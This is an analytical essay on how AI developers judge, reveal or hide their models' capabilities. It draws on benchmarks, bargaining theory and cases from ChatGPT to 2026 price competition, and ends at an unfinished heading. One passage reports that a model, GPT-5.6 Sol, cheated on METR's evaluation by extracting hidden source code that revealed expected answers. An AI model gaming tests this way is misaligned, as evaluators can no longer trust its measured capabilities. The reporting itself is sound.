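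The lower score came from the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The higher one came from the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. With that harness, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning switched off. On the Standard harness, Astra scored lower with reasoning set to low (17.5%) than with no reasoning (35.2%).

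OpenAI had already complained about the Standard harness in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The company's staff were surprised when an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored only 7.8%. They found that the harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so it had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history grew past 175,000 characters. Fixing both problems raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an interest in the higher number, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra later showed a similar effect, and the foundation now publishes results from both harnesses.

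ARC Prize recommends the Standard harness for comparing models like for like, and on that harness the score rose from Sol's 7.8% to Astra's 62.7%. Astra scored 99.9% on the other harness, which keeps the model's memory intact. Customers use the model that way, so the 99.9% may be the better guide to how strong a competitor OpenAI is. To make that comparison, a rival would need a score for its own model with its own preferred settings. Simon Willison, a software developer, pointed out that Anthropic's competing model, Claude Fable 5, had no published ARC-AGI-3 result at all when Astra came out. Much of the press compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, though the scores came from different harnesses. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW's own coverage made this mistake.

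A model's behaviour can also spoil a measurement. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long humans take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

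| How METR counts cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR does not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. The lowest would put Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, and the highest is nearly seven working weeks. A shortage of long tasks also makes measurement harder. In January, METR (2026) counted only 31 tasks of eight hours or more among its 228 tasks.

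METR still judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, but it based this on scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The judgment may well be right, but it does little to help a rival tell whether OpenAI has moved ahead of that trend. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions.

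Errors like these slow down the learning described earlier. Suppose half the results in the three-wins example depend only on the test settings, so either side is equally likely to win them. B's chance of winning a round then falls from 0.7 to 0.6 if it is strong and rises from 0.4 to 0.45 if it is weak. Each win multiplies the odds that B is strong by 1.33 instead of 1.75, so B now needs five wins in a row to persuade A. OpenAI's numbered releases from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 came about seven weeks apart on average, and at that pace the fifth win would come seven months after the first.

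### When every leader scores near the ceiling

A benchmark stops distinguishing between developers once they can all solve nearly everything in it. OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the ceiling of three tests, scoring 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 100% on the cybersecurity test ExploitBench. The third was ARC-AGI-3, which was about six months old, and Astra reached its ceiling with the higher of its two scores.

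Suppose a developer improves its model enough to double the odds of a correct answer on every question. On a 100-question test, a model that used to get 50 right would now get about 67, while one that used to get 98 right would get about 99. Luck alone typically produces a difference of about seven answers between two scores near 50 and nearly two between scores near 98. A rival would therefore probably notice the improvement if the old score was near 50 but miss it if the old score was near 98.

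A perfect score shows that a developer is at least good enough for the test, but not how much better it is. If a weak B and a strong B would both score close to 100%, the result should leave A as unsure as before. Harder tests restore some of the information. On ExploitGym, another cybersecurity test, Willison gives Astra's score as 42.4% and Sol's as 30.3%, both well below the maximum.

### How long a ranking lasts

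GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Seventeen other models then held first place up to June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks each. Of these, OpenAI's o1 led the longest, at 98 days. The best score rises by 14 points a year, or about two points in seven weeks, which is less than the uncertainty in a single model's score. GPT-5.5 Pro, for example, scores 161.3, with an interval from 158.4 to 170.3. Some of that uncertainty probably affects all models alike, so comparisons between them may be more reliable than the intervals suggest. Still, a new model has often taken first place before anyone could be confident that the previous leader was really ahead.

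Small leads can also disappear when Epoch AI recalculates the index. In June 2026, the news site ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had reached first place with 161 points, one more than GPT-5.5 Pro. In another version of Epoch AI's data, Fable 5 has 161.0 points and GPT-5.5 Pro leads it by 0.3. At the recent rate, 0.3 points is about a week of progress.

These figures count individual models, though, and the model that replaces the leader may come from the same company. OpenAI led without interruption for about seven months, from April to November 2025, as o3, o3-pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro followed one another at the top. A rival can therefore rely on a ranking of companies for longer than a ranking of models, but it can't infer from the ranking how soon the second-place company will release something better.

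### Google after ChatGPT

If demonstrations help developers settle, rivals should at some point respond to one by asking for less. Google's response to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, is an early test of this.

Google did not think it was behind. It had built its own conversational system, LaMDA, and its researchers had invented the transformer, the design behind both companies' language models. CNBC reported that chief executive Sundar Pichai and head of AI Jeff Dean told employees that December that Google had similar technology but had to move more cautiously because mistakes would hurt its reputation. So ChatGPT's release mainly showed Google that the public badly wanted a chatbot and that OpenAI would release one despite its errors. It revealed relatively little about OpenAI's capability.

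Nico Grant and Cade Metz reported in the *New York Times* that Google's management had declared a "code red" and that Pichai had redirected several teams to work on AI products. Pichai later said on a *Times* podcast that he had not issued a code red himself. A month after the first report, the *Times* described an internal presentation of Google's plans to speed up its product reviews and "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept. Google announced its chatbot Bard in February 2023 and merged its two main AI laboratories in April.

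Google also reacted to outdated information about OpenAI. According to OpenAI's documentation, GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, three months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT on a weaker model. Google could not have learned from studying ChatGPT that OpenAI already had a stronger model.

### American and Chinese developers after DeepSeek R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025. It published the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained system) and a paper on how it trained the model, so rivals could run R1 on their own machines instead of trusting DeepSeek's reported scores. DeepSeek reported that R1 scored 79.8% on a mathematics competition, compared with 79.2% for OpenAI's o1. It charged $2.19 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $60.

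American executives drew different conclusions from this evidence. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote on Reddit that his company would still produce better models but would "maintain less of a lead" than before. This is a rare public case of a leader lowering its estimate of its own advantage. Fearon had looked for such cases in international crises and found no clear one. Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued in an essay that DeepSeek's earlier model V3, on which R1 was built, roughly matched American models seven to ten months older, and that its low cost fit the existing trend. He concluded that the United States should enforce its limits on chip exports to China more firmly to widen the gap.

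Altman also promised to bring some releases forward. OpenAI released o3-mini on 31 January, 11 days after R1, but it had said in December that it planned to launch the model around the end of January. R1 may have affected the terms of release more than the date. Three days after R1 came out, Altman announced that people who used ChatGPT for free would get o3-mini too. In August, OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b, after Altman had said that the company had been on the wrong side of history about open models.

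Chinese companies reacted in more varied ways. Alibaba released a new model on the first day of the Lunar New Year holiday, which Reuters took as a sign of the pressure from DeepSeek. Tencent conceded part of the market to DeepSeek when it began offering R1 in its own products, but it kept developing its own models.

### OpenAI after Gemini 3

Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025. It scored 153.4 on Epoch AI's index, three points above GPT-5 Pro, OpenAI's best model at the time. That gap equals about 11 weeks of progress at the usual rate. The Information reported that Altman had warned OpenAI staff before the launch that Google's progress could create temporary economic headwinds for the company.

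On 1 December, Altman declared a code red of his own in a memo that The Information and the *Wall Street Journal* described. OpenAI would postpone advertising, shopping and health agents, and a personal assistant called Pulse, and reassign people to improve ChatGPT. He also told staff that a model due the following week was ahead of Gemini 3 in internal tests. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, 23 days after Gemini 3. It scored 153.8 on the index, just above Google's model, and the Pro version scored 154.7.

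No company can design and train a leading model in 23 days. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told reporters that the extra resources had helped but were not the reason for the release that week. When Gemini 3 made OpenAI look about 11 weeks behind, OpenAI was already preparing a comparable model. A rival that relied on the public gap and asked for a larger share of the market would have overestimated its own position.

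Altman told CNBC on the day of the launch that Gemini 3 had hurt OpenAI's figures less than he had feared. In January the company announced advertising tests, so it had only briefly set aside the projects named in the memo.

### A price war in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI have since competed on price as well. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its score on Epoch AI's index was barely distinguishable from GPT-5.5 Pro's. In September, OpenAI priced GPT-6 Astra at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, the same as Anthropic charged for Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1. Willison called Astra "clearly OpenAI's Fable competitor". In November, OpenAI charged 20% less for GPT-6.2 Astra, at $8 and $40.

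This time OpenAI made the comparison itself, claiming, according to IBTimes UK, that the new Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 percentage points on Agents' Last Exam at about 5% of the estimated cost per task. Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, while Fable's covered 113 because the leaderboard had excluded nine in which a fallback model was used. On its launch page, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI promises customers better results at lower cost. The matching price and the direct comparison make it plausible that OpenAI cut its price in response to Anthropic, but OpenAI did not say so, and a more efficient model would have been a reason to lower prices anyway.

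### What the reactions can prove

In all of these cases, at least one major rival competed harder, and none of the leading developers proposed a settlement. We don't know whether demonstrations intensify the race, because we can't tell what Google would have done in 2023 without ChatGPT, or when OpenAI would have released GPT-5.2 without Gemini 3. The o3-mini case shows how easily a planned release can be mistaken for a reaction. The sample is also biased, because journalists report a code red but rarely hear about it when executives look at a rival's model and decide to change nothing.

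Release dates give rough evidence of whether OpenAI sped up under pressure. It released GPT-5.1 five days before Gemini 3 and 98 days after GPT-5. Its next four numbered versions came 40 days apart on average. The shorter intervals are consistent with a response to pressure, but a single earlier interval is a weak baseline, and OpenAI also released GPT-5 Pro during those 98 days. Better coding tools could also have shortened the later intervals.

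The cases don't refute the bargaining models either, since developers can work harder in the weeks after a rival's release and still reach a deal later. Powell's objection about long conflicts is stronger, because the leaders were still undercutting each other in late 2026, after more than three years of competing releases.

### Developers that stepped back

Some developers did give up. Inflection AI, an American start-up, announced in March 2024 that its new model reached 94% of GPT-4's average performance with 40% of the training computation. Less than two weeks later, Microsoft hired two of its founders and most of its staff, and Inflection turned to selling services to businesses. Microsoft reportedly paid about $650 million, mostly for a licence to Inflection's models. By its own account, Inflection was close to the frontier, so a capability gap alone doesn't explain its exit. The cost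 of staying there may have mattered more, in which case Inflection was short of resolve in the sense used earlier.

Kai-Fu Lee's company 01.AI looks more like a developer that learned it was behind. The *Financial Times* reported in March 2025 that 01.AI had stopped training its own large models from scratch and was selling products built on DeepSeek's. DeepSeek's R1 can't have been the only reason, because Lee had said in early January, before R1 was released, that 01.AI would no longer try to build the largest models. DeepSeek's V3, released in late December, may have influenced that decision, but training costs were already a heavy burden for a start-up.

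Apple had far more money than either. In January 2026, Apple and Google announced that Google's Gemini would form the basis of the next generation of Apple's own models. The companies said in a joint statement that Apple had carefully evaluated the alternatives and found Google's technology the most capable. This is the clearest case of a company that compared itself with a rival and accepted a smaller role. Apple could do so because it makes most of its money from devices, which it can keep selling with another company's model in them. It could also put the terms in an ordinary commercial contract that courts would enforce.

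## How developers hide or overstate what they have

Apple could test the alternatives before choosing Google's models because the sellers wanted its business. A competitor rarely gets such help. It mostly sees what a developer chooses to show, and the developer knows who is watching. The misleading scores described so far came mainly from differences in test settings, but a developer may also deliberately make itself look stronger or weaker than it is.

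### Claims that anyone could make

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it, isn't bound by it, and can't be checked on it. A developer's boast about a model that no outsider has seen is cheap talk. In the running example, A ignores B's claim to be strong because a weak B would make the same claim. *Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev 2010) explains that the usual remedy is for the strong side to do something that uses so many resources or carries so much risk that a weak side would not copy it, even if copying it would convince the opponent.

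An expensive signal doesn't always show that a developer is strong. Suppose A would offer an even split to a B it believed was strong, and would otherwise demand 0.9 of the total. A weak B would gain 0.4 from being believed, because it would get 0.5 instead of 0.1. A strong B would gain only 0.1, because it can already get 0.4 by racing. If both could send the signal for the same amount of money, the weak B would be willing to pay more. The signal separates them only if it costs a weak B more than 0.4 and a strong B less than 0.1. An expensive launch event fails this test. Solving a problem that no released model can solve may pass it, because a strong developer already has the system it needs, while a weak one would have to build it first.

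A side that really is strong can send a credible signal without sacrificing much. Lindsey (2015), in *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War*, argues that soldiers and leaders have often found ways to do this. In 1887, during difficult negotiations with Russia, Bismarck showed the Russian ambassador his secret treaty with Austria. A developer could similarly let an outsider run its internal model for an afternoon. If proof is that easy, a rival should have some reason to doubt the claims of a developer that refuses to provide it.

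### Why silence should give the weak away

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently worked out this argument in 1981. *Module 4*, a set of Duke University lecture notes (Jiang, 2025), illustrates it with an owner who wants to sell a firm for as much as possible. The owner knows what the firm is worth, but buyers know only that its value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The owner can prove the value or stay silent, but can't lie.

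If no owner disclosed anything, buyers would pay the average value, 1/2. Any owner whose firm is worth more than that would therefore prove its value. Buyers would then realise that the remaining firms are worth between 0 and 1/2, and would pay only 1/4 for one. Owners of firms worth between 1/4 and 1/2 would then disclose too, lowering the price of the rest to 1/8. The process continues until every owner whose firm is worth more than 0 has disclosed its value.

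Buyers pay the average value of the silent firms for any one of them. The best firm in any silent group is worth more than that average, so its owner always prefers to disclose. Jiang writes the condition for the best silent firm to gain nothing by disclosing as v* = E[v | v ≤ v*], where v* is that firm's value, and only v* = 0 satisfies it. Economists call this process unravelling.

If voluntary disclosure worked among AI developers, A would assume that a silent B was weak. It would demand 0.6 from a B that proved its strength and 0.9 from one that didn't. Either kind of B would accept, so there would be no race. Real developers are much less open. Jiang lists two assumptions behind the result: buyers know that the owner always has the information, and disclosure costs nothing. Neither holds for a developer with an internal model.

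### Nothing to show, or too much to lose

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, examined why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without changing the firm's future earnings. He argued that they do so because investors can't tell a manager who is hiding a bad forecast from one who has no forecast.

In the example of the firm for sale, suppose there is a one in four chance that the owner has no proof of its value. Owners who can prove a value above 1/3 do so, and owners whose proof shows a lower value stay silent. Buyers can't tell these silent owners from those without proof, so the price of a silent firm is the average value of the whole group, which is 1/3. In general, if p is the chance that an owner has no proof, that price is √p/(1 + √p). Even a 4% chance keeps the bottom sixth of informed owners silent.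 An AI developer whose latest model is still in training or testing is like an owner without proof, so a developer with a disappointing model can pretend to be still testing it.

Disclosure can hurt a developer because it helps competitors. Robert Verrecchia (1983) showed that when proving a firm's value has a fixed cost, owners of low-value firms stay silent. If values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, a cost of 0.1 keeps owners of firms worth less than 0.2 silent, and a cost of 0.25 keeps half of all owners silent. OpenAI left the model's size, training data and training compute out of its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, citing both competition and safety.

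In these two models, the developers that stay silent are mostly weak. Strong developers may stay silent too if disclosure does more harm to more capable developers, because rivals have more to copy from a better system. In the running example, a strong B stays silent if disclosure harms it at all, even by giving away a minor technique. A leaves it 0.4 of the prize if it proves its strength, and it gets the same on average if it stays silent and races. A then can't tell whether a silent B is strong or weak, so it makes the bold demand and risks a race. To get a strong B to disclose, A would have to promise it more than 0.4 and keep that promise after learning the secret.

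### Why a strong developer might hide

Developers can themselves create uncertainty about what they have. *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War* (Meirowitz and Sartori, 2008) models two states that start with no private information, invest in military capacity and then bargain. Each state has an incentive to keep the other uncertain about how much it has invested, even though this creates a risk of war.

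In the running example, suppose B starts out weak and can secretly invest 0.15 to become strong. If A were sure that B had invested, it would demand only 0.6, and B could have got the same terms without investing. If A were sure that B hadn't invested, it would demand 0.9, and B would have done better to invest. In the only stable outcome, both choose at random, with B investing 60% of the time and A demanding 0.9 half the time. A strong B refuses that demand, so there is a 30% chance of a race, even though the two developers began with no secrets.

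Secrecy also keeps rivals from acting in time. Debs and Monteiro (2013), in *Known Unknowns*, found that if states can see each other's military investments perfectly, peace prevails, because the threat of a preventive war deters any large build-up. If a build-up can go undetected, a state may be tempted to finish it in secret, before its rival can stop it. A developer that learns of a rival's breakthrough early can respond without force, by bidding for the rival's researchers, reassigning its own or lobbying for restrictions.

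Slantchev developed his model of feigned weakness to explain why China hid its strength before attacking in the Korean War. In November 1950, American commanders believed that at most about 70,000 Chinese "volunteers" faced more than 440,000 United Nations troops. More than 300,000 Chinese soldiers had in fact entered North Korea, marching at night and hiding by day, and they shattered the UN offensive. Yet an open mobilisation might have achieved China's aim of stopping American forces from uniting Korea without a battle. Slantchev argues that China had an incentive to show its strength to get better terms, but also a conflicting incentive to hide it to gain an advantage in battle.

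In his model, the side with private information makes the demand, so suppose B demands a share of the prize. A can accept or race. Racing lowers each side's payoff by 0.1, and if A races, it can also run a crash programme that lowers its own payoff by another 0.1. A thinks B is equally likely to be weak or strong.

| B's chance of winning the race | B is weak | B is strong |
|---|---|---|
| A runs no crash programme | 0.3 | 0.7 |
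| A runs a crash programme | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The crash programme is worth its cost to A only if A believes the probability that B is strong is above one third. In equilibrium, a weak B always demands 0.53, while a strong B demands 0.53 half the time and 0.7 the other half. When B demands 0.53, A believes the probability that B is strong is exactly one third, and it accepts. When B demands 0.7, A refuses 56% of the time and then races with the crash programme. A strong B gets 0.53 on average whichever demand it makes, so it gains nothing by revealing its strength more often.

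Here a strong B feigns weakness to avoid a race against a rival on full alert. In other cases B may want the race. If B would do better racing even a prepared A than having the modest demand accepted, it makes that demand only if A might refuse it, hoping to race A unprepared. Trager's *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* has a similar result for resolve, in which states that are willing to fight imitate those that are not, to catch the other side unprepared.

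In Slantchev's model, a strong B feigns weakness less often when A's crash programme would do it more damage. If the programme cut a strong B's chance from 0.7 to 0.4 instead of 0.5, A would run it whenever it thought the probability that B was strong was above one fifth. A modest demand would then have to be better evidence of weakness to stop A from running the programme, so a strong B could make one only a quarter of the time.

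After Google released Gemini 3, OpenAI declared a code red and began a crash programme to catch up. Google could have tried to avoid this response by releasing a weaker model and keeping Gemini 3 for internal use, but it would have given up the customers that Gemini 3 won. We know of no documented case of a leading AI developer hiding its best model to avoid alarming a rival, though successful concealment would leave little evidence.

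Baliga and Sjöström mention the milder strategy of refusing arms inspections. A country that does this may deter its enemies, who fear that it is armed, without provoking neighbours who only want security.

### Capabilities that stop working once known

Some capabilities, unlike a new tank, lose their value when a rival learns about them. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) describes how the United States tracked Soviet missile submarines in the 1960s and kept its success secret for fear that the Soviets would make their submarines quieter. A spy ring told the Soviets, and the Americans needed years to recover some of their ability to track the submarines.

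*Conceal or Reveal?* (Green and Long, 2020), a later study of the same contest, identifies two conditions that make a state more likely to reveal a secret capability. One is that the capability isn't unique, so the state could replace it if disclosure ruined it. The other is that the adversary may be unable to develop countermeasures.

This suggests that AI developers should be more secretive about methods than about equipment. A rival can copy a new training technique soon after learning how it works, and the developer may not have another one ready. A developer loses nothing when a rival sees its huge data centre, because the rival would need years and billions of dollars to match it. Developers do tend to advertise their data centres and say little about training, although data centres would also be hard to hide.

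A state can sometimes reveal a capability while hiding how it works. According to Green and Long, the United States let the Soviets learn in the 1980s that its stealth aircraft worked, while feeding them false details about how. In 1988, the CIA still had no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter stealth. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, recommends, as a general approach, revealing what a system can do and concealing the technical data. AI developers can do this easily because a model's answers don't show how it was built, although rivals can still train on those answers.

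### Why developers show off

A demonstration may persuade a rival to give up. In *Designing Dynamic Contests* (2019), Kostas Bimpikis, Shayan Ehsani and Mohamed Mostagir modeled a research contest in which the participants don't know whether the goal is achievable. News that a rival has made progress discourages those who are behind, because they are now less likely to win, but it also encourages them, because it is evidence that the goal can be reached. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager cite the model for the first effect in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), noting that competitors who learn they are far behind may give up.

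Demonstrating progress can discourage a rival or encourage it, depending on the size of the lead. Suppose staying in the contest costs developer A 0.15 and the prize is worth 1. A thinks there is an even chance that the goal is achievable, and a 40% chance of winning if it is. Continuing is worth 0.2 to A, so it stays in. Developer B then demonstrates that the goal is achievable and that B is ahead. If B's lead cuts A's chance of winning to 10%, continuing is worth only 0.1 and A quits. If it cuts that chance only to 30%, continuing is worth 0.3 and A has more reason to stay in than before.

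OpenAI may have helped its rivals by previewing o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, in September 2024. By the end of January 2025, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Google had all released reasoning models of their own. They may already have been working on these models, but they learned from o1 that the approach worked.

Besides its rivals, a developer's audience includes the investors, researchers and customers it needs, all of whom prefer a likely winner. Holmes makes the same point about alliances, and adds that appearances can mislead even specialists. Soviet warships looked invincible because they carried their missiles, guns and antennae in full view on deck. American ships stored their missiles inside the hull and looked unimpressive, although their technology was far better. Benchmark scores are a similar display for an AI developer that is raising money, since they are easy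 to see and can make its technology look better than it is.

A developer may want its investors to think it is strong and its rivals to think it is weak. It can show investors an internal model under a confidentiality agreement, but there are too many customers and job applicants to do the same with them. If it publishes a result to reach them, its rivals see the result too.

### Seventeen wins in a row

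When developers have so much to gain from a high score, a weak developer will look for easy ways to get one. In the earlier updating example, three straight wins by B were enough to make A moderate its demand. Suppose a weak B can tune its entries to the test, for example by training on similar questions or by testing many versions and submitting the one that scores highest. Tuning raises its chance of winning a round from 0.4 to 0.65, close to a strong B's 0.7, without making it more likely to win the race.

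Each win now multiplies the odds that B is strong by only 0.7/0.65, or about 1.08. The odds start at 3 to 7 and must reach 3 to 2, which is 3.5 times as high. After sixteen wins, A is 58% sure that B is strong, and after seventeen, just over 60% sure. At OpenAI's recent pace of about seven weeks between numbered releases, seventeen releases would take more than two years.

| Who tunes | A strong B wins | A weak B wins | Straight wins needed | Chance that a strong B achieves them |
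|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.7 | 0.4 | 3 | 34% |
| Only a weak B | 0.7 | 0.65 | 17 | 0.2% |
| Both kinds | 0.85 | 0.65 | 5 | 44% |

A strong B will almost certainly lose at least once in seventeen rounds, and each loss cancels about two wins. On average, a strong B needs more than 220 releases to convince A, which would take about thirty years at one release every seven weeks. In practice, A can no longer learn anything from the leaderboard.

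Tuning by weak developers hurts a strong B that doesn't tune, because its wins now look like theirs. This gives B a reason to tune too, so tuning can spread to developers that have nothing to hide. If B can raise its own chance of a win to 0.85, it needs only five straight wins.

These figures assume that A knows what a weak B is doing. If A takes the results at face value, it still moderates its demand after B wins three rounds, believing there is a 70% chance that B is strong when the correct figure is 35%. A weak B that tunes wins its first three rounds 27% of the time, compared with 6% without tuning, and if it keeps releasing, it is certain to fool A eventually. A rival that trusts the results is therefore too generous to weak developers, though suspecting tuning would make it too sceptical of strong ones.

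### Llama 4 and the Chatbot Arena

On 5 April 2025, Meta released two models, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick. It advertised a score of 1417 for Maverick on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two anonymous models and vote for the better one. That score put Maverick in second place, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

But Meta got that score with a version that people could not download. Its announcement called this an "experimental chat version", and the model's answers were noticeably longer and more cheerful. LMArena, the organisation that runs the site, said Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to voters. LMArena then tested the public version, which TechCrunch found in 32nd place on 11 April.

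Meta denied separate rumours that it had trained the models on test questions. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* in January 2026 that the results had been "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different versions of the model for different benchmarks. He had left Meta on poor terms with its new AI leadership, but his account fits the difference between the two versions.

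The deception, if it was one, lasted less than a week. Outsiders could uncover it because Meta had published the public model's weights, so anyone could run that model and notice the difference. A company that keeps its weights private would be harder to catch, though its customers might still notice that the model performed worse than its score suggested.

Meta took advantage of rules on Chatbot Arena that favoured large companies. A company could test several versions of a model privately, withdraw those that scored badly and publish only the best. Singh, Nan and colleagues documented this in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). They analysed about two million votes on 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025, and queried the site to find out which companies were testing unannounced models. Meta had tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4.

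A developer that submits many entries and publishes only the best score can gain from luck alone. If a score has a typical random error of 10 points, the best of 27 identical entries will on average score about 20 points too high. Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of one model to the site, and the copies scored 17 points apart.

Large companies also received more data from Arena. The study estimates that Google got 19.2% of it and OpenAI got 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models got 29.7% between them. To measure how much this data helps, the researchers trained a model on mixtures containing different shares of it. Raising the share from zero to 70% raised the model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on a test built from similar questions.

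LMArena disputed the study, replying that any provider could submit as many versions as it liked and that votes cast after a model's release correct for a lucky start. The second point is a good answer to the concern about luck when testing many versions, but it doesn't address training on the site's data, which raises a model's score for as long as people ask similar questions. Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, which sells competing models, so they had an interest in the outcome too, but others can check their training experiment.

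### Results without the system

A developer can also publicise what a system has done without releasing the system. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious security flaws in widely used software, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic did not offer the model to the public, but gave access to about a dozen partners and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers found them. The partners included Google, a direct rival.

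Most of the flaws were still unrepaired, so Anthropic could not describe them without helping attackers. For some of them, it published cryptographic hashes of its findings instead. A hash is a short string computed from a document. It doesn't reveal the contents, but once Anthropic publishes the document, anyone can confirm that the two match. Rivals can therefore eventually check a claim that they would otherwise have to take on trust.

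Outsiders also tested the model. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that it completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in three of ten attempts, which no earlier model had done. The security company AISLE reported that small, cheap models could also spot several of the flaws when given the relevant pieces of code. This narrows the apparent gap but doesn't close it, because much of the work is finding the right piece of code in a large program.

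OpenAI's release of mathematics in October 2026 was a clearer case of a developer publishing results without releasing the system behind them. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, it published 722 manuscripts that an unreleased model had produced. Many came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. These proofs are close to an ideal signal of capability because rivals can easily verify them without trusting OpenAI, a developer with weak models could not easily produce hundreds of them, and the proofs reveal little about how OpenAI trained the model. The results without formal proofs are weaker evidence, since OpenAI warned that they could contain errors.

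Even a perfect proof leaves a rival unsure how capable the model that produced it is. The proof doesn't show how many attempts the model made or how much computation the search took. A developer also chooses which successes to publish, so a rival would need to know how many problems the model had failed to solve. A model that is excellent at mathematics, where a computer can check its work, may be much less capable of running a company's research.

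### Telling strategy from ordinary delay

None of this shows that Anthropic or OpenAI withheld a model to gain an advantage over its rivals. A developer may hold a model back because it is dangerous or too expensive to run for millions of people, or because the product around it isn't ready. OpenAI said that after finishing GPT-4, it spent much of the time before release making the model safer, though the delay hid the model from rivals whatever the motive.

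The explanations do predict different behaviour, though.

| Reason for holding a model back | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Safety | Outside testers get access, and the release follows new safeguards whatever rivals do |
| Cost | High prices or rationed use, followed by wider access when more chips arrive |
| Product timing | A release close to a date set before the rival's latest launch |
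| Hiding strength | No announcement, little outside testing and heavy use inside the company |
| Exaggerating strength | Selected successes, no failure rates and publicity timed to a funding round |

Mythos Preview doesn't fit the fourth row, since Anthropic publicised its abilities and let outsiders test them. It fits the first row fairly well, and a company hoarding a weapon would be unlikely to help repair the flaws it exploits. But it also fits the second. Anthropic charged its partners five times as much per token as it charged for Claude Opus 4.6, so a general release might have strained its supply of chips. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to customers about two months later, which is consistent with either explanation. The announcement was also good publicity, and Anthropic may have had more than one reason for limiting the release.

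The most useful evidence about the mathematics model would be how many problems OpenAI tried, how much computation it used and what reason it gives for the delay when it releases the model. A rival could also watch the timing, since safety is a less likely explanation for the delay if OpenAI releases the model within days of a competitor publishing similar results.

A rival usually has to respond before such evidence arrives. When developers stay silent for innocent reasons more often, a rival can infer less from silence, so a developer with something to hide can more easily stay silent too. In Dye's example, raising the chance of an innocent explanation from one in four to one in two raises both the price of a silent firm and the share of informed owners who prefer to say nothing from 0.33 to 0.41.

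## Whether knowing a rival's capability makes the race safer

Knowing how strong a rival is may help two developers settle, as discussed above, but if they keep racing, it also affects how careful they are. A developer that learns it is far ahead has time for another month of testing, but it may skip the testing if it learns that its rival is only a week behind.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice for teams competing to build the first advanced AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues later generalised the model and applied it to states. Neither version lets the two sides make a deal. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the winner of such a race may gain so much power that it makes little sense to treat the outcome as something the sides divide between them, as Fearon does, so they ask instead how likely the race is to end in disaster.

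### A choice between safety and speed

Each of two developers starts with a capability x, which depends on things it can't change quickly, such as its money and talent. All values from 0 to μ are equally likely. The developer then chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1, and its performance in the race is x − s.

Full safety therefore lowers a developer's performance by exactly one unit, and μ measures how much developers can differ in capability relative to that loss. If μ is 3, a strong developer can take every precaution and still outperform a weak one that takes none. If μ is 0.5, even the strongest developer would lose to the weakest if it took every precaution and the weakest took none.

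The winner uses its system, which works safely with probability s. If it does, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − η, where η is the enmity between them. Otherwise there is a disaster, and both get 0. At η = 0.9, a rival's safe win is 90% as bad as a disaster. Enmity can be high because the two sides hate each other, or because the technology is so powerful that coming second is ruinous.

In Armstrong and colleagues' version, the developer with the higher performance always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck. If the two performances are k₁ and k₂, the first developer wins with probability

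e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂)),

where m is the decisiveness of the race. With a performance lead of 0.1, a developer wins 52% of the time if m is 1, 62% if m is 5, and 73% if m is 10. As m grows without limit, the better performer is certain to win, as in the original model.

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low when researchers must search through many ideas to find one that works, and high when the new technology is an improved version of an existing one. If progress in AI comes mainly from scaling up methods that every developer knows, the race is probably quite decisive. If it depends on an idea that nobody has had yet, a weaker developer may win.

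### Perfect decisiveness, worked by hand

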